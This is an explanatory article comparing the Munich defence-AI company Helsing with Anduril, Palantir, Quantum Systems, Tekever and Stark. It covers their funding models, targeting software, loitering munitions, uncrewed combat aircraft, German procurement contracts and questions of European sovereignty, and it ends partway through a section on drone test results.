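# Helsing compared with Anduril and other defence-AI companies

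## What are Helsing, Anduril and Palantir, and why are they compared?

Helsing is a Munich company that develops artificial intelligence for armed forces and builds drones and aircraft that run on it. Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded it in March 2021. Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry, Reil had founded a video-game company, and Köhler was a machine-learning engineer. That November, Helsing raised its first large sum, €100 million, from the investment firm of Spotify founder Daniel Ek, who now chairs Helsing. A funding round in July 2026 valued the company at $18 billion, which makes it Europe's largest defence startup, according to *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

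Journalists usually introduce Helsing by comparing it to one of two American companies, Palantir or Anduril. Their choice depends a good deal on what Helsing has just announced.

Palantir is the oldest of the three. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded it in 2003, and its first product helped intelligence analysts search and link data across separate databases. The CIA's venture fund was an early investor, and American intelligence agencies were the first important customers. Palantir has since gone public and also sells to companies and civil authorities. *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026) reports that European armed forces, police forces and health services use its software.

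Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality firm Oculus to Facebook, founded Anduril in 2017 with four partners, three of whom came from Palantir. Its first product was a solar-powered surveillance tower with cameras and radar, which the US border agency installed along the Mexican border. The American armed forces are now its main customer, and it also sells to Australia and Britain.

Anduril and Helsing are both defence-AI companies, venture-backed firms that build weapons or military systems around their own AI software. Helsing began with software alone. The World Economic Forum's undated company profile, *Helsing*, mentions no drone or aircraft and describes the company's aim as turning "unstructured sensor data into information advantage" for democratic governments. Helsing's main customers so far are Germany, Britain and Ukraine, and Germany pays for much of what goes to Ukraine.

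### Who pays for development

Helsing and Anduril both develop products with their investors' money, then offer the finished products to defence ministries at a fixed price. This sets them apart from prime contractors, the large established arms makers, such as Lockheed Martin and Rheinmetall, that governments hire to deliver whole systems. Traditionally, a ministry specifies what it needs, picks a contractor and pays for the development. When nobody can predict the cost, the ministry often reimburses the contractor's spending and adds a fee, an arrangement known as cost-plus.

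In a hypothetical example, an army wants 1,000 drones that are expected to cost €100 million to develop and €50,000 each to make. Under a cost-plus contract, the army reimburses all costs and pays fees of €8 million for development and €4,000 per drone. The fees are set in advance because American law forbids fees that grow as costs grow. A self-funded company pays for development itself and charges €200,000 per drone.

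| Invented case | Cost-plus: army pays | Cost-plus: company's result | Self-funded: army pays | Self-funded: company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drones, all to plan | €162m | +€12m | €200m | +€50m |
| 1,000 drones, development costs €50m more | €212m | +€12m | €200m | 0 |
| Army loses interest and buys none | €108m | +€8m | 0 | −€100m |
| Army buys 3,000 | €270m | +€20m | €600m | +€350m |

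The cost-plus contractor makes a modest profit whatever happens. The self-funded company must sell 667 drones before it makes a profit, and then earns €150,000 on each additional one. Such companies therefore need patient investors and want large orders early. The last row matters to the taxpayer because a fixed price protects the army from cost overruns but not from a generous margin, unless a rival offers something similar for less.

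Helsing's founders defend the model by arguing that it is faster. At a press day in July 2025, described in Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), they said research and development makes up around 3% of spending at traditional contractors and 30% to 40% at companies like theirs. They argued that this moves the risk from government to investors. These figures somewhat favour the newcomers, since a young firm with few sales and a lot of venture capital will almost automatically have a high research share. Scherf also argued in Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* that if everyone had waited for state contracts before starting on pandemic vaccines, "we'd still be wearing masks". That comparison is slightly weakened by the fact that governments did commit billions to vaccines in advance.

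In practice the distinction between the two kinds of company is less clear. Prime contractors also accept fixed prices, sometimes at a loss. Boeing has lost more than seven billion dollars on a tanker aircraft that it agreed to develop at a fixed price. Helsing, in turn, also works to government requirements. In November 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026), it handed the source code of MissionOSBw to BAAINBw, the procurement office of the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces). MissionOSBw is mission software, which combines sensor data, plans tasks and coordinates aircraft or weapons, and is distinct from the basic controls that keep an aircraft in the air. It forms the core of a state procurement project, so Helsing's work on it is much closer to what a prime contractor ordinarily does.

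### Altra and Maven

Helsing is compared with Palantir because both make software that finds targets. Helsing's main product of this kind for land forces is Altra, which the company calls a "recce-strike" platform, meaning it links reconnaissance to attack.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a howitzer. According to Helsing's own description, *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, AI on board the drone helps to identify and locate the gun, even where jamming has knocked out satellite navigation. The drone sends its live feed to a ground station, where Altra combines it with feeds from other drones and reports from human spotters into one target picture, which soldiers can also see on handheld devices. The software then suggests a weapon, and an operator decides. If the operator chooses artillery, Altra automatically corrects the aim as the shells land. The operator can instead send a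 group of drones, timed to arrive together or in numbers too large for the defenders to stop them all.

Altra has open interfaces, and Helsing says it already works with the main European artillery systems. In September 2025, Helsing and Systematic, a Danish maker of command software, agreed to connect their programs. Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, quotes the aim as "less operators and more drones". The British Army has tried Altra as part of ASGARD, a project to find and strike targets faster and at longer range. defence-industry.eu's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting* mentions successful trials on NATO's eastern flank, but of ASGARD as a whole rather than Altra specifically. Helsing advertises "a 10x force multiplier" but gives no measurement to support the figure.

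Palantir's counterpart is the Maven Smart System. Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch, using image-recognition software. Google did some of the early work but withdrew after its staff protested, and Palantir later became the main supplier. The present system takes in satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and written reports. Algorithms mark possible vehicles, launchers or buildings on a shared map, where an analyst can check each one against other sources. Once someone has approved an object as a target, the software proposes aircraft or guns that could reach it and passes the task along.

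Altra and Maven follow much the same steps: they collect information, merge it, propose an action and hand over to a weapon. They differ mainly in who uses them. Altra is for people close to the fighting, with a drone overhead and a battery of guns behind them, while Maven serves headquarters that watch a whole theatre of war. The companies also differ in what they sell. Palantir sells software but no weapons (its closest product to military hardware is a truck-mounted ground station for the US Army), so Maven has no Palantir drone to recommend. Helsing makes the HX-2 drone, which it designed to work with Altra from the start. This creates a conflict of interest, which open interfaces reduce but don't quite remove.

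In November 2026 Helsing introduced Clarity, a product that competes with Maven. *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the company's account of how it works. Clarity draws on sensor feeds, open sources, written reports and the systems a unit already uses. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that each carry out part of the analysis on their own, search this material for military equipment and positions. The agents share what Helsing calls an ontology, a common map of how the data fits together. Palantir uses the same word for the core of its own software. Clarity puts forward a target only when independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms. It then prepares the information the weapon needs. The German trade publication hartpunkt explicitly calls Clarity targeting software in the headline of its report, *Helsing stellt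 neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026).

All of this comes from Helsing's own description. As Stanciuc noted, the company did not disclose whether any armed force uses Clarity or when it would enter service. Maven has been in use for years. A Reuters report from the same month, published in The Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, describes it as the Pentagon's core military software and as widely used by Ukraine. NATO's top commander, an American general, told Reuters he had not yet found anything else that could combine such diverse data as flexibly. For now, then, Helsing competes with Palantir almost entirely for future orders.

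### The Bundeswehr and Palantir

Those future orders are a real prospect, because Germany, Helsing's home market, wants a system like Palantir's Maven but does not want to buy Maven itself. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber command, ruled out buying Maven for the time being. By September the Bundeswehr was examining 30 AI tools, most of them German, according to *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027, with full introduction expected in 2028.

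In November one unnamed source familiar with the matter told Reuters that the ministry had cut the field to a handful of candidates and that Palantir was not among them. According to the account in The Jerusalem Post, the source conceded that none of the candidates would match Palantir's capabilities, but said they would be good enough and should manage about 80% of what the Bundeswehr needs within a year. This fits the position Daum took in April, though Reuters reported that he ruled Maven out only for now.

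The reason for accepting the missing fifth is technological sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to use, change and keep supplying a system without another state's permission. Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz endorsed the idea in July 2026, in a joint declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. Stanciuc (2026), in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, reports that the backbone's starting point is Arcadia, a French military AI platform. France plans to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027 and wants several suppliers for it, so Helsing could end up competing with a project that its own government has endorsed, or supplying parts of it. Helsing is trying to be early, and has said it could deliver a first version of Clarity within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському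 військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting.

German officers will presumably meet Maven anyway, since NATO commands use it.

### From software supplier to arms maker

Helsing is both an AI company and a drone maker, and its move from AI into drones and air defence explains why Anduril has become a closer comparison than Palantir. Reports from the day it presented its Clarity software emphasised different sides of the company. *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by the Deccan Chronicle, called it "a German dronemaker". In the German trade press, Linnemann's *Clarity* (2026) described it as an AI company returning to its roots after a year of drones and air defence.

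In its first years Helsing put its software into other companies' machines, so it depended on those companies. It signed a partnership with Rheinmetall in September 2022 and one with the Swedish aircraft maker Saab a year later, and worked on the electronic-warfare version of the Eurofighter. The partnership with Rheinmetall ended in 2024, and Rheinmetall turned to Helsing's competitor Auterion.

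By then Helsing had already developed the HF-1, a cheap strike drone with a plywood body, which Ukrainian manufacturers built and Germany paid for. On 2 December 2024 Helsing (2024) announced the HX-2, an electric drone of its own design and production with a range of up to 100 kilometres. The HX-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, can search or wait over an area, and destroys itself when it dives on the target.

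In June 2025 Helsing agreed to buy Grob Aircraft, a Bavarian maker of light aircraft, where it is now developing a jet-sized combat aircraft with no pilot on board. In October it announced the purchase of Blue Ocean, an Australian maker of underwater drones. Journalists at the press day in July had already asked whether Helsing was losing focus by working on land, in the air and at sea. Köhler answered that the underlying technology was largely shared. According to Resilience Media, he said the same program runs Helsing's AI models in the Eurofighter and on a small drone. He also argued that if Europe has one small startup for drones, another for underwater sensors and a third for aircraft, an American company with many times the resources will eventually wipe them all out.

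He may have had Anduril in mind. The steps described for Altra also fit Anduril's central product, Lattice, well. Lattice collects data from towers, radars, cameras and drones. It merges the data so that an object detected by three sensors appears only once on the screen, and classifies the object as, for example, a person, a truck or a drone. A single operator can then assign a task, and the software divides the work among the available machines. Anduril offers Lattice to other manufacturers, much as Helsing does with Altra, but it has sold the software together with its own hardware since the first border tower.

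That hardware now includes counter-drone interceptors, loitering munitions, cruise missiles, rocket motors, a large uncrewed submarine and an uncrewed combat aircraft called Fury. Anduril entered several of these lines by acquiring the drone maker Area-I in 2021, the underwater firm Dive Technologies in 2022 and Fury's designer, Blue Force Technologies, in 2023. Helsing took the same approach with Grob and Blue Ocean, buying small manufacturers that know how to build the vehicles and adding its own software.

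Anduril sells one system, Lattice, for land, sea and air, while Helsing has a separate product for each job: Altra on land, Lura for underwater listening, Centaur for air combat and Cirra for electronic warfare. Helsing also still sells software for other companies' equipment. In November 2025, almost a year after its HX-2 drone appeared, Helsing (2025) announced a contract worth at least €100 million to supply Cirra for the Eurofighter over three years, as part of a set of sensors made by Saab.

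## How far does the comparison with Anduril hold?

Helsing has followed Anduril into drones, underwater vehicles and combat aircraft, but it is much smaller and, in most of these fields, some years behind.

### Money and revenue

Both companies are private, so people usually measure their size by valuation, which is what the whole company would be worth at the price investors paid for some of its shares.

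| | Helsing | Anduril | Anduril as a multiple of Helsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest large funding round | $1.8bn (July 2026) | $5bn (May 2026) | 2.8 |
| Valuation in that round | $18bn | $61bn | 3.4 |
| Valuation in employee share sale | none | about $90bn (October 2026) | 5.0, against Helsing's July figure |
| Revenue in 2025 | not published | $2.2bn | unknown |

The $90 billion valuation deserves some caution. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff in 16 countries could sell shares at $94.80 each, up to a total of about $1.3 billion. That is less than 1.5% of the company, and none of the money goes to Anduril. The price is still consistent with the funding talks reported in July in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). That round might have two stages, with the second at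 a higher price and perhaps tied to financial targets. Lockheed Martin was worth $130 billion at the time, on annual sales of more than $70 billion.

Anduril's valuation rests mostly on sales it has yet to make. In May investors valued the company at about 28 times its 2025 revenue, and in October at about 41 times. Some of the growth is already visible. In October 2026 Anduril announced a single US Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion, more than its total revenue in 2025.

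The same calculation is impossible for Helsing because the only revenue figures in circulation are for 2022 and 2023. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, cites Helsing's German accounts and puts its revenue at €1.2 million in 2022 and €9.6 million in 2023. Helsing had no drone of its own design on sale then. To match Anduril's multiples, it would have needed 2025 revenue of roughly $650 million (at the May price) or $440 million (at the October price).

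Later filings are little help. In June 2026, the newest accounts in Helsing's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) were for 2024. Helsing's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2024* classes one of the group's companies, Helsing Germany GmbH, as "small". Under German law, a small company may keep its income statement private. To qualify, it must stay below at least two of three limits: €15 million in revenue, €7.5 million in assets and 50 employees. The group raises billions, so it must do most of its business through its other companies.

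Published figures show that Anduril is worth three to five times as much as Helsing, but not how the two compare in sales, growth or losses. Helsing has probably yet to earn much of its German revenue. In early November 2026, its loitering munitions for the Bundeswehr were still a few weeks from completing their technical qualification, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026).

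### Centaur, CA-1 Europa and Fury

Helsing had an AI pilot for combat aircraft, Centaur, before it had an aircraft to put it in. Anduril started with the aircraft, buying a design called Fury that the US Air Force has since flown with another company's AI.

Helsing trains Centaur by having it repeat the same kinds of simulated battle and learn which manoeuvres tend to win. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab flew it three times in a Gripen E, the newest version of its fighter, with a pilot on board who could take back control. The flights rehearsed combat beyond visual range, in which opponents fight with radar and missiles without seeing each other. A pilot who fires early stays further from danger, but the missile arrives with less energy and the target can more easily outrun it. After firing, the pilot wants to turn away from any missile fired back, but not so far that the radar loses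 the target. Centaur flew these manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire.

The trials showed that software trained in simulation could handle a real fighter, but not that it fought better than a human. Centaur faced another real aircraft, an older Gripen D, only on the third flight. Nobody fired a missile, and Saab and Helsing published no score. Even three clear wins would have been weak evidence, since a pilot of equal skill would win three fights in a row one time in eight.

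ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) reported that Centaur repeatedly beat human pilots in simulated air combat in September 2026. *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* reported that this was a demonstration for Germany's digital minister. The simulator may have favoured Centaur, which had learned to fly in that kind of environment. The human pilots also lacked the physical sensations of flight, on which they rely more than software does.

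Helsing wants to put Centaur into CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft about 11 metres long and weighing up to four tonnes at take-off. It presented the design in September 2025 and plans a first flight in 2027 and entry into service in 2029. According to *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026), the aircraft is meant to attack ground targets, so victories in simulated air combat are rather weak evidence of how well it would do its main job.

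Work on the hardware is progressing, though. In February 2026 Helsing (2026) announced a partnership with the German sensor maker Hensoldt. In July HENSOLDT (2026) said it was supplying the first three sets of CAIRAS, an infrared system that warns the aircraft of approaching missiles.

Anduril's Fury is further along than Helsing's CA-1. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build and test the first of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. Fury and CA-1 belong to the same class, but their initial tasks differ because the Air Force wants its aircraft mainly for air-to-air combat at first. Fury, which the Air Force calls the YFQ-44A, first flew on 31 October 2025. The Air Force planned to decide on series production in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Even if Helsing keeps to its schedule, CA-1 will first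 fly at least 14 months after Fury did.

Anduril is less dominant in software than its size suggests. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was testing Fury with mission software from Shield AI, an American competitor. The Air Force could do this because it owns the reference architecture, the rules for how autonomy software connects to the aircraft. Anduril has its own Lattice-based software for the same task, but the Air Force can replace it.

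Helsing has competition at home as well. In March 2026 Airbus (2026) said it was working to offer the German air force an operational system by 2029, the year Helsing wants CA-1 in service. Airbus is fitting its own mission system, MARS, to the Valkyrie, an existing aircraft from the American company Kratos. It was preparing two Valkyries for a first flight with MARS later in 2026. Airbus thus avoids designing a new airframe, while Helsing has to finish an aircraft and its software at the same time.

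### CFSN and the source code of MissionOSBw

Germany's largest known commitment to Helsing's aircraft software followed the failure of a much bigger project. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to give Germany, France and Spain a new fighter, accompanying drones and a network to connect them. The fighter project collapsed in June 2026 after a long dispute between Airbus and France's Dassault over who would lead the work. Helsing already had a role in FCAS. According to the German electronics company Rohde & Schwarz, BAAINBw signed a contract on 7 August 2023 with a consortium that included Helsing, a Rohde & Schwarz subsidiary and IBM to supply the "AI backbone", a platform for developing the system's AI.

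Germany then started a national project for the network, called the Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus (CFSN). The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026) reported in June, based on documents Politico had seen, that Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract with Helsing. The company was to deliver two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, two ground control stations, the operating system and the autonomy software. It would also hand over a state-owned reference architecture that other suppliers could later connect their products to. The subcontractors were to include the missile maker MBDA Germany, Hensoldt, Rohde & Schwarz and Helsing's own subsidiary Grob.

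According to the documents, the ministry had considered four main contractors, including Airbus, and concluded that only Helsing had supplied all the required evidence. It wanted to use a national-security exemption to avoid an ordinary EU tender. Officials noted that it was contradictory to give a single supplier a project meant to counter dependence on one supplier.

The payment terms were unusual for Helsing too. According to The Next Web, the state would reimburse the company for experimental work up to a ceiling. This is close to a cost-plus contract, so Helsing carries much less risk on this project than on the products it develops with its investors' money.

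Parliament dealt with less than €580 million. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026), the defence committee's agenda for 8 July, lists a contract for only "Stufe 1" (stage 1) of CFSN. The budget committee approved the project that month. CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026), which carries a notice from the Bundeswehr's equipment press office, puts its volume at more than €220 million. If the June documents were right about the total, some €360 million would presumably remain for the second stage, which the ministry planned for 2027 without another committee vote.

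The November notice gives no date of signature for the contract. Stage 1 is very probably in force, because the notice describes the MissionOSBw code as a central result of CFSN, and Helsing is unlikely to have delivered it without a contract. There is no similar evidence for stage 2, so the phrase "a €580 million contract" currently describes a plan.

Holding the code makes the state less dependent on the original supplier. Suppose the German air force wants to add a new radar to an uncrewed aircraft in 2032. With a closed system, it has to ask the original supplier, which can charge more because nobody else can do the job. MissionOSBw has open interfaces, so another company can write the radar module and connect it. If the interface itself needs changing, BAAINBw can have its own programmers or one of Helsing's competitors do it. The notice calls this arrangement "Government Open Source",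 meaning that the state holds the code and can adapt it for other weapon systems, although the code is not public.

This independence has limits. Helsing delivered the first release, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026), and its developers still have to test it on the experimental aircraft. The code is also a base for separate modules, including those for autonomy. The notice does not mention Centaur. If the air force uses Centaur as a module and receives only the finished program, it could remove Centaur but not repair it. A state that owns code also needs people who understand it, and for some years those will mostly be Helsing's engineers.

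The German approach resembles the American one for Fury, except that in Germany the company writing the common base is also building its own aircraft. Helsing could write the rules in a way that suits CA-1. State ownership of the code makes this easier to detect, provided BAAINBw has somebody else check it.

### Does buying from Helsing make Europe more independent?

Helsing promises that CA-1 will advance defence technology within "a sovereign European technology architecture". Airbus also calls MARS, the system it is installing in American aircraft, "sovereign". Both uses are defensible, because technological sovereignty depends on who owns the supplier, where it produces, whose export rules apply and who can change the software, and a system can be sovereign in some of these respects but not others.

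Helsing's ownership is clearly more European than Anduril's. Großwald, a news service on European defence, describes the company as still predominantly European-owned after the July funding round. Yet eight of the nine investors it names for that round are North American, including the lead investor Dragoneer, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and the Canadian pension investor CPP. Dina noted the contrast between this North American money and the sovereignty that Helsing sells to European governments.

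Both descriptions can be true. An investment of $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, including the new money, buys a tenth of the company. Even if all of it had come from America, most of the ownership would have stayed the same. But American funds had also invested in earlier rounds, and "predominantly" could mean 55% or 85%. The German government has some protection because it can review foreign purchases of 10% or more of an arms maker. American shareholders below that level cannot simply order Helsing to stop deliveries, but they can press for an early sale or stock-market listing, and Helsing has reason to listen if it needs their money for its next round.

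Anduril is catching up on European production. In December 2026 it signed an agreement with the state-owned Polish arms group PGZ to deliver the Barracuda-500 and transfer technology for it, according to hartpunkt's *PGZ und Anduril schließen Vertrag zur Produktion des Marschflugkörpers Barracuda-500 in Polen* (2026). The Barracuda-500 is a comparatively cheap cruise missile with a range of about 900 kilometres. Anduril had already agreed with Rheinmetall in June 2025 to develop European versions of Barracuda and Fury, a year after Rheinmetall's partnership with Helsing ended. Such a partnership is far from being an order, but it gives Anduril a local partner that European ministries know well.

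Local production could also give Anduril access to European money. The EU's SAFE programme lends member states up to €150 billion for arms purchases, and Poland has the largest allocation, almost €44 billion. The programme's rules, adopted in May 2025, limit parts from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries to 35% of the cost of a product's components. A Barracuda imported complete from the United States would fail this test, but one with a Polish body, warhead and fuel system might pass. Since the end of May 2026, SAFE has also generally required at least two countries to buy together, so Poland would need a partner for a new order.

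For more complex products, including large drones, SAFE also requires that the supplier be able to change the design without restrictions from a country outside the programme. This condition does not apply to missiles. Anduril can therefore qualify for loans more easily with its Barracuda missile than with its Fury drone. Even if Fury were built in Europe, Washington would also have to give up its power to restrict changes to the design.

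Anduril's greatest difficulty is export control. American law continues to apply to weapons that a foreign factory makes from American technical data. Poland would need Washington's permission to pass Polish-built Barracudas on to Ukraine, even if the factory is Polish-owned.

Helsing can spare Germany that problem as long as its products contain no American parts subject to the same rules. This risk is real for aircraft. In 1978 the United States stopped Sweden from selling its Viggen fighter to India because the plane's engine was derived from an American design. The Gripen E that carried Centaur also has an American engine.

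For other European countries the advantage is smaller, because they would need permission from Berlin instead. In January 2023 Poland wanted to give Ukraine some of its German-made Leopard 2 tanks and had to wait for Germany to agree. After that, Poland might reasonably doubt that a German drone would give it much more freedom than an American missile. Helsing's case is strongest in Germany and in countries that consider Berlin more predictable than Washington.

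Helsing has now delivered source code to a European state, but that code is for MissionOSBw, which it wrote for a state project. Buyers of Altra or the HX-2, which Helsing developed with its own money, do not necessarily get the same access. Anduril's agreement with PGZ provides for technology transfer, but that term can cover anything from assembly drawings to the right to rewrite the guidance software. Only the right to rewrite the software would let Poland adapt the missile to new Russian jamming without asking Anduril. A ministry that wants access to source code has to negotiate for it with either company.

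## How does Helsing compete with Quantum Systems, Tekever and Stark?

Of these three rivals, only Stark sells the same kind of weapon as Helsing. Quantum Systems and Tekever make drones that find targets, and compete with Helsing mainly for investment and defence budgets.

Quantum Systems, based in Gilching near Munich, is six years older than Helsing. Florian Seibel, a former Bundeswehr helicopter pilot, founded it in 2015 and at first sold drones for farming and surveying. Its best-known military drone, Vector, takes off vertically, then flies like a small aeroplane and sends back video. Germany had supplied Ukraine with 619 of them by April 2025. In July 2026 the company raised $1.2 billion, which more than doubled its valuation to $8 billion (Singsit, 2026, *German deftech Quantum Systems lands $1.2bn Series D at $8bn valuation*). Helsing's Altra software needs video from reconnaissance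 drones like Vector, so the two companies could just as well work together as compete.

Tekever started in Lisbon in 2001 and now does much of its business in Britain. Its surveillance drones watch the English Channel for the British government, which has also paid to send others to Ukraine. In May 2025 Tekever announced a valuation of more than £1 billion and a plan to invest £400 million in Britain over five years. The same month, the Royal Air Force presented StormShroud, a Tekever AR3 drone that jams enemy radar so that crewed fighters can get through. StormShroud is Tekever's closest overlap with Helsing, whose Cirra software deals with enemy radar for the Eurofighter.

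Seibel founded Stark in 2024, after the German government had approached him about armed versions of Quantum Systems' drones, as he told Resilience Media. Stark's loitering munition, Virtus, has been in use in Ukraine since summer 2025. In Virtus's first strike there, a Quantum Systems Vector drone found the target and passed on the coordinates, according to Militarnyi's *German Companies TDW and STARK Successfully Test LION STRIKE 110 Warhead*. Together, Vector and Virtus do roughly what Helsing offers with Altra and the HX-2, but they come from two companies and an army can buy either one separately.

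### Peter Thiel's stake in Stark

Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel has invested in both of Seibel's companies, and his stake in Stark drew criticism in February 2026, just before Stark's first large German contract. The Green lawmaker Jeanne Dillschneider said Thiel "openly rejects our democracy" and complained that the government could not explain how much influence he had. Defence minister Boris Pistorius replied that Thiel held less than 10% and had no access to the company's operations. Defense News (2026) reported that Pistorius was satisfied with Stark's written commitment on this.

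In June, Thiel's investment firm Founders Fund and the American investor Sequoia led a €500 million funding round for Stark. The NATO Innovation Fund, which allied governments finance, also took part. The round valued Stark at €3.5 billion or more according to Großwald's *Berlin Drone-Maker STARK Raises €500m at a €3.5bn-Plus Valuation*, but reportedly at close to €3 billion according to Lunden's (2026) *Stark confirms monster €500M funding round, reportedly approaching a €3B valuation*. At those valuations, the investors in the round together bought between 14% and 17% of the company. Thiel's combined holding could now be above or below the 10% at which Berlin can review foreign purchases. Seibel is now only an investor in Stark, and Uwe Horstmann has run it since October 2025.

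### How the HX-2 finds its way

The HX-2 weighs about 12 kilograms, carries up to 5 kilograms of explosives and takes off from a catapult. Helsing says it has a range of up to 100 kilometres and a speed of around 220 km/h, though some Ukrainian reports put these at up to 120 kilometres and 250 km/h, according to Ukraine's state-owned UNITED24 Media. Stark says Virtus has a range of more than 130 kilometres and cruises at 120 km/h. An HX-2 at top speed would reach a target 60 kilometres away in about 16 minutes and a Virtus at cruising speed in half an hour, but Virtus can wait longer over the area.

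Near the front, Russian jammers drown out satellite navigation signals. A drone can still estimate its position from its speed and direction, but the error keeps growing. If its wind estimate is off by three metres per second, its position estimate is off by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. The HX-2 corrects such errors by matching roads, field edges and buildings in its camera's view of the ground to a stored map. Jammers cannot interfere with this because it uses no radio signal. But the camera has to see the ground, so low cloud, fog or fresh snow can disrupt the matching.

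Jammers also attack the radio link between drone and operator, and map matching does not prevent this. The operator needs the link to see the video and confirm a target. Once the target is confirmed, the software can steer the drone into it even if the link breaks, according to Odessa Journal. If the link breaks earlier, the operator cannot confirm a target and the attack usually fails.

### The Bundeswehr contracts

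The German defence ministry originally planned framework contracts worth up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. A framework contract sets terms and a maximum value, but the buyer firmly orders only part of that value at first. Rheinmetall also wanted to take part but failed to produce a working demonstrator for the Bundeswehr's tests, according to the news site DroneXL (2026).

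On 25 February 2026, the Bundestag's budget committee approved a first order of about €268 million each for Helsing and Stark. It also cut the ceiling to €1 billion per company and required a new vote for anything beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026), although Defense News described the €1 billion as coming on top of the first order. The governing parties voted in favour, while the Greens and the Left criticised the deal (Connor and Shelton, *Germany news*, 2026). The cut removed almost two thirds of Stark's possible contract and about a third of Helsing's.

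Parliament also wanted regular reports, and the contracts let the state withdraw if a drone fails qualification, the official tests a weapon must pass before the armed forces may buy it in quantity. The ministry wants the drones for its new armoured brigade in Lithuania in 2027, so to save time it had soldiers train on them while testing continued. This raises the risk that soldiers train on a weapon that later needs changes.

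Rheinmetall caught up within two months. The budget committee approved its contract on 15 April, and Rheinmetall (2026) announced the signature a week later, with a first order of around €300 million for its FV-014 drone and deliveries from the first half of 2027. The framework could reach almost €2.4 billion, according to Defensemirror.com's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026). The ministry said it wanted three suppliers because one might never reach series production and because drones with different abilities give commanders more choice. Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' defence budget expert, told Defense News that lawmakers could later steer money to whichever drone proved best. Helsing's first order is therefore little guarantee of another.

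Virtus hit hard targets with live warheads in late August, and the HX-2 did so in mid-November at the Meppen test centre, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The tests were one part of qualification, which neither drone had completed by then.

The Bundestag allows the ministry to buy series drones only after a model has qualified, as Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) explains. The state had therefore firmly ordered only the munitions it needed for testing, and most of the €268 million was still conditional in November. The companies may not have to finance the whole wait themselves, since Helsing's draft contract, which Politico saw in February, provided for a 15% advance, or about €40 million.

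The procurement office expected first deliveries and troop training before the end of 2026 (Höller, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, 2026). Neither company appears to have announced a delivery to the Bundeswehr by early December. Stark says it will deliver its several thousand drones within two years of qualification, so the brigade in Lithuania may have only some of them when it becomes fully operational at the end of 2027. Stark also has a customer in Denmark, where a reconnaissance regiment has completed its training on Virtus (hartpunkt, *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein*, 2026).

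### Hits and misses

Stark's worst results came in army trials. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Stark's Virtus drone had missed on all four attempts in two exercises, one with the British Army in Kenya and one at Munster in northern Germany. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) says that one drone at Munster missed its target by more than 150 metres and crashed into a wood. In *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a Stark spokesperson told Militarnyi that the exercises were experimental and that the company had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. This does not contradict the Financial Times report, because a mission can succeed without a strike.

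People in the industry, including Stark's competitors, defended the company in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. They argued that early failures are a normal part of development and that large contractors have them too, only in private. The investor Nicholas Nelson disagreed, saying people should be "a lot less forgiving" of poor performance in defence. The defenders' argument is reasonable for a prototype, but weaker once a company advertises the prototype as a finished weapon.

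By December 2025, however, Germany's top soldier, General Carsten Breuer, was citing hit rates above 90% from tests at the Bundeswehr's Altmark training centre, DroneXL (2026) reported. A drone that hits 90% of the time would miss all four targets in only one of every 10,000 sets of four attempts, so Stark must have fixed something, or the later tests were easier.

Helsing's drones did well on training grounds and much worse at the front. All 17 HX-2 test flights in the German trials of October 2025 succeeded, according to DroneXL. In a later exercise with the US Army, the drone hit 15 of 17 targets, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.

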